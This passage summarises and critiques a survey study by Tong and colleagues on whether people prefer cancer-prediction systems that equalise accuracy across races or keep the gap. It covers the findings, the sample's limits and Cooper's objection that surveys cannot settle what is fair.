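The survey's 28 questions combined seven versions of the separate models' accuracy with four versions of the amount of data. When the separate models were equally accurate, participants preferred the equal systems. When they differed by 10 points, the system that kept the difference got the highest average rating. It rated significantly higher than the system that equalized at the average, but its lead over the one that equalized at the higher level was less certain (p < 0.1 in three of four comparisons).

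When the race with less accurate predictions had 3 or 20 times as much data as the other, keeping the difference in accuracy was significantly more popular in three of four comparisons. A lack of data could not explain the difference in those cases, so participants may have concluded that cancer was harder to predict in that race. When the race with more accurate predictions had more data, the ratings did not differ significantly.

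Tong and colleagues conclude that people often consider parity unfair when the groups really differ. But in the example, equality at the higher level is better for Race B and no worse for Race A, so concern for anyone's welfare does not easily explain a preference for keeping the difference. The researchers suggest that participants took the original accuracies as a reference point. Participants may also have doubted that the better system was possible.

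The study provides limited evidence on the dispute over risk thresholds. The researchers varied accuracy rather than the distribution of risk because they thought base rates would confuse people. Of 380 people who started the survey, 186 did not finish, and checks for consistency and attention reduced the sample to 85. Participants were between 21 and 42 years old, and 52 of them rated their knowledge of machine learning above the middle of the scale. The significance tests treated the ratings as independent, although the same people had rated all three systems.

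In 2020, Cooper had already questioned whether surveys like this can settle what is fair. People can hold unfair views, and they disagree deeply about policies such as affirmative action, so an average rating may hide this conflict. Cooper suggests that the choice of a fairness measure should depend more on the community that the decisions affect most. Tong and colleagues, however, recruited mainly through university mailing lists, graduate dormitories and online groups for data scientists.
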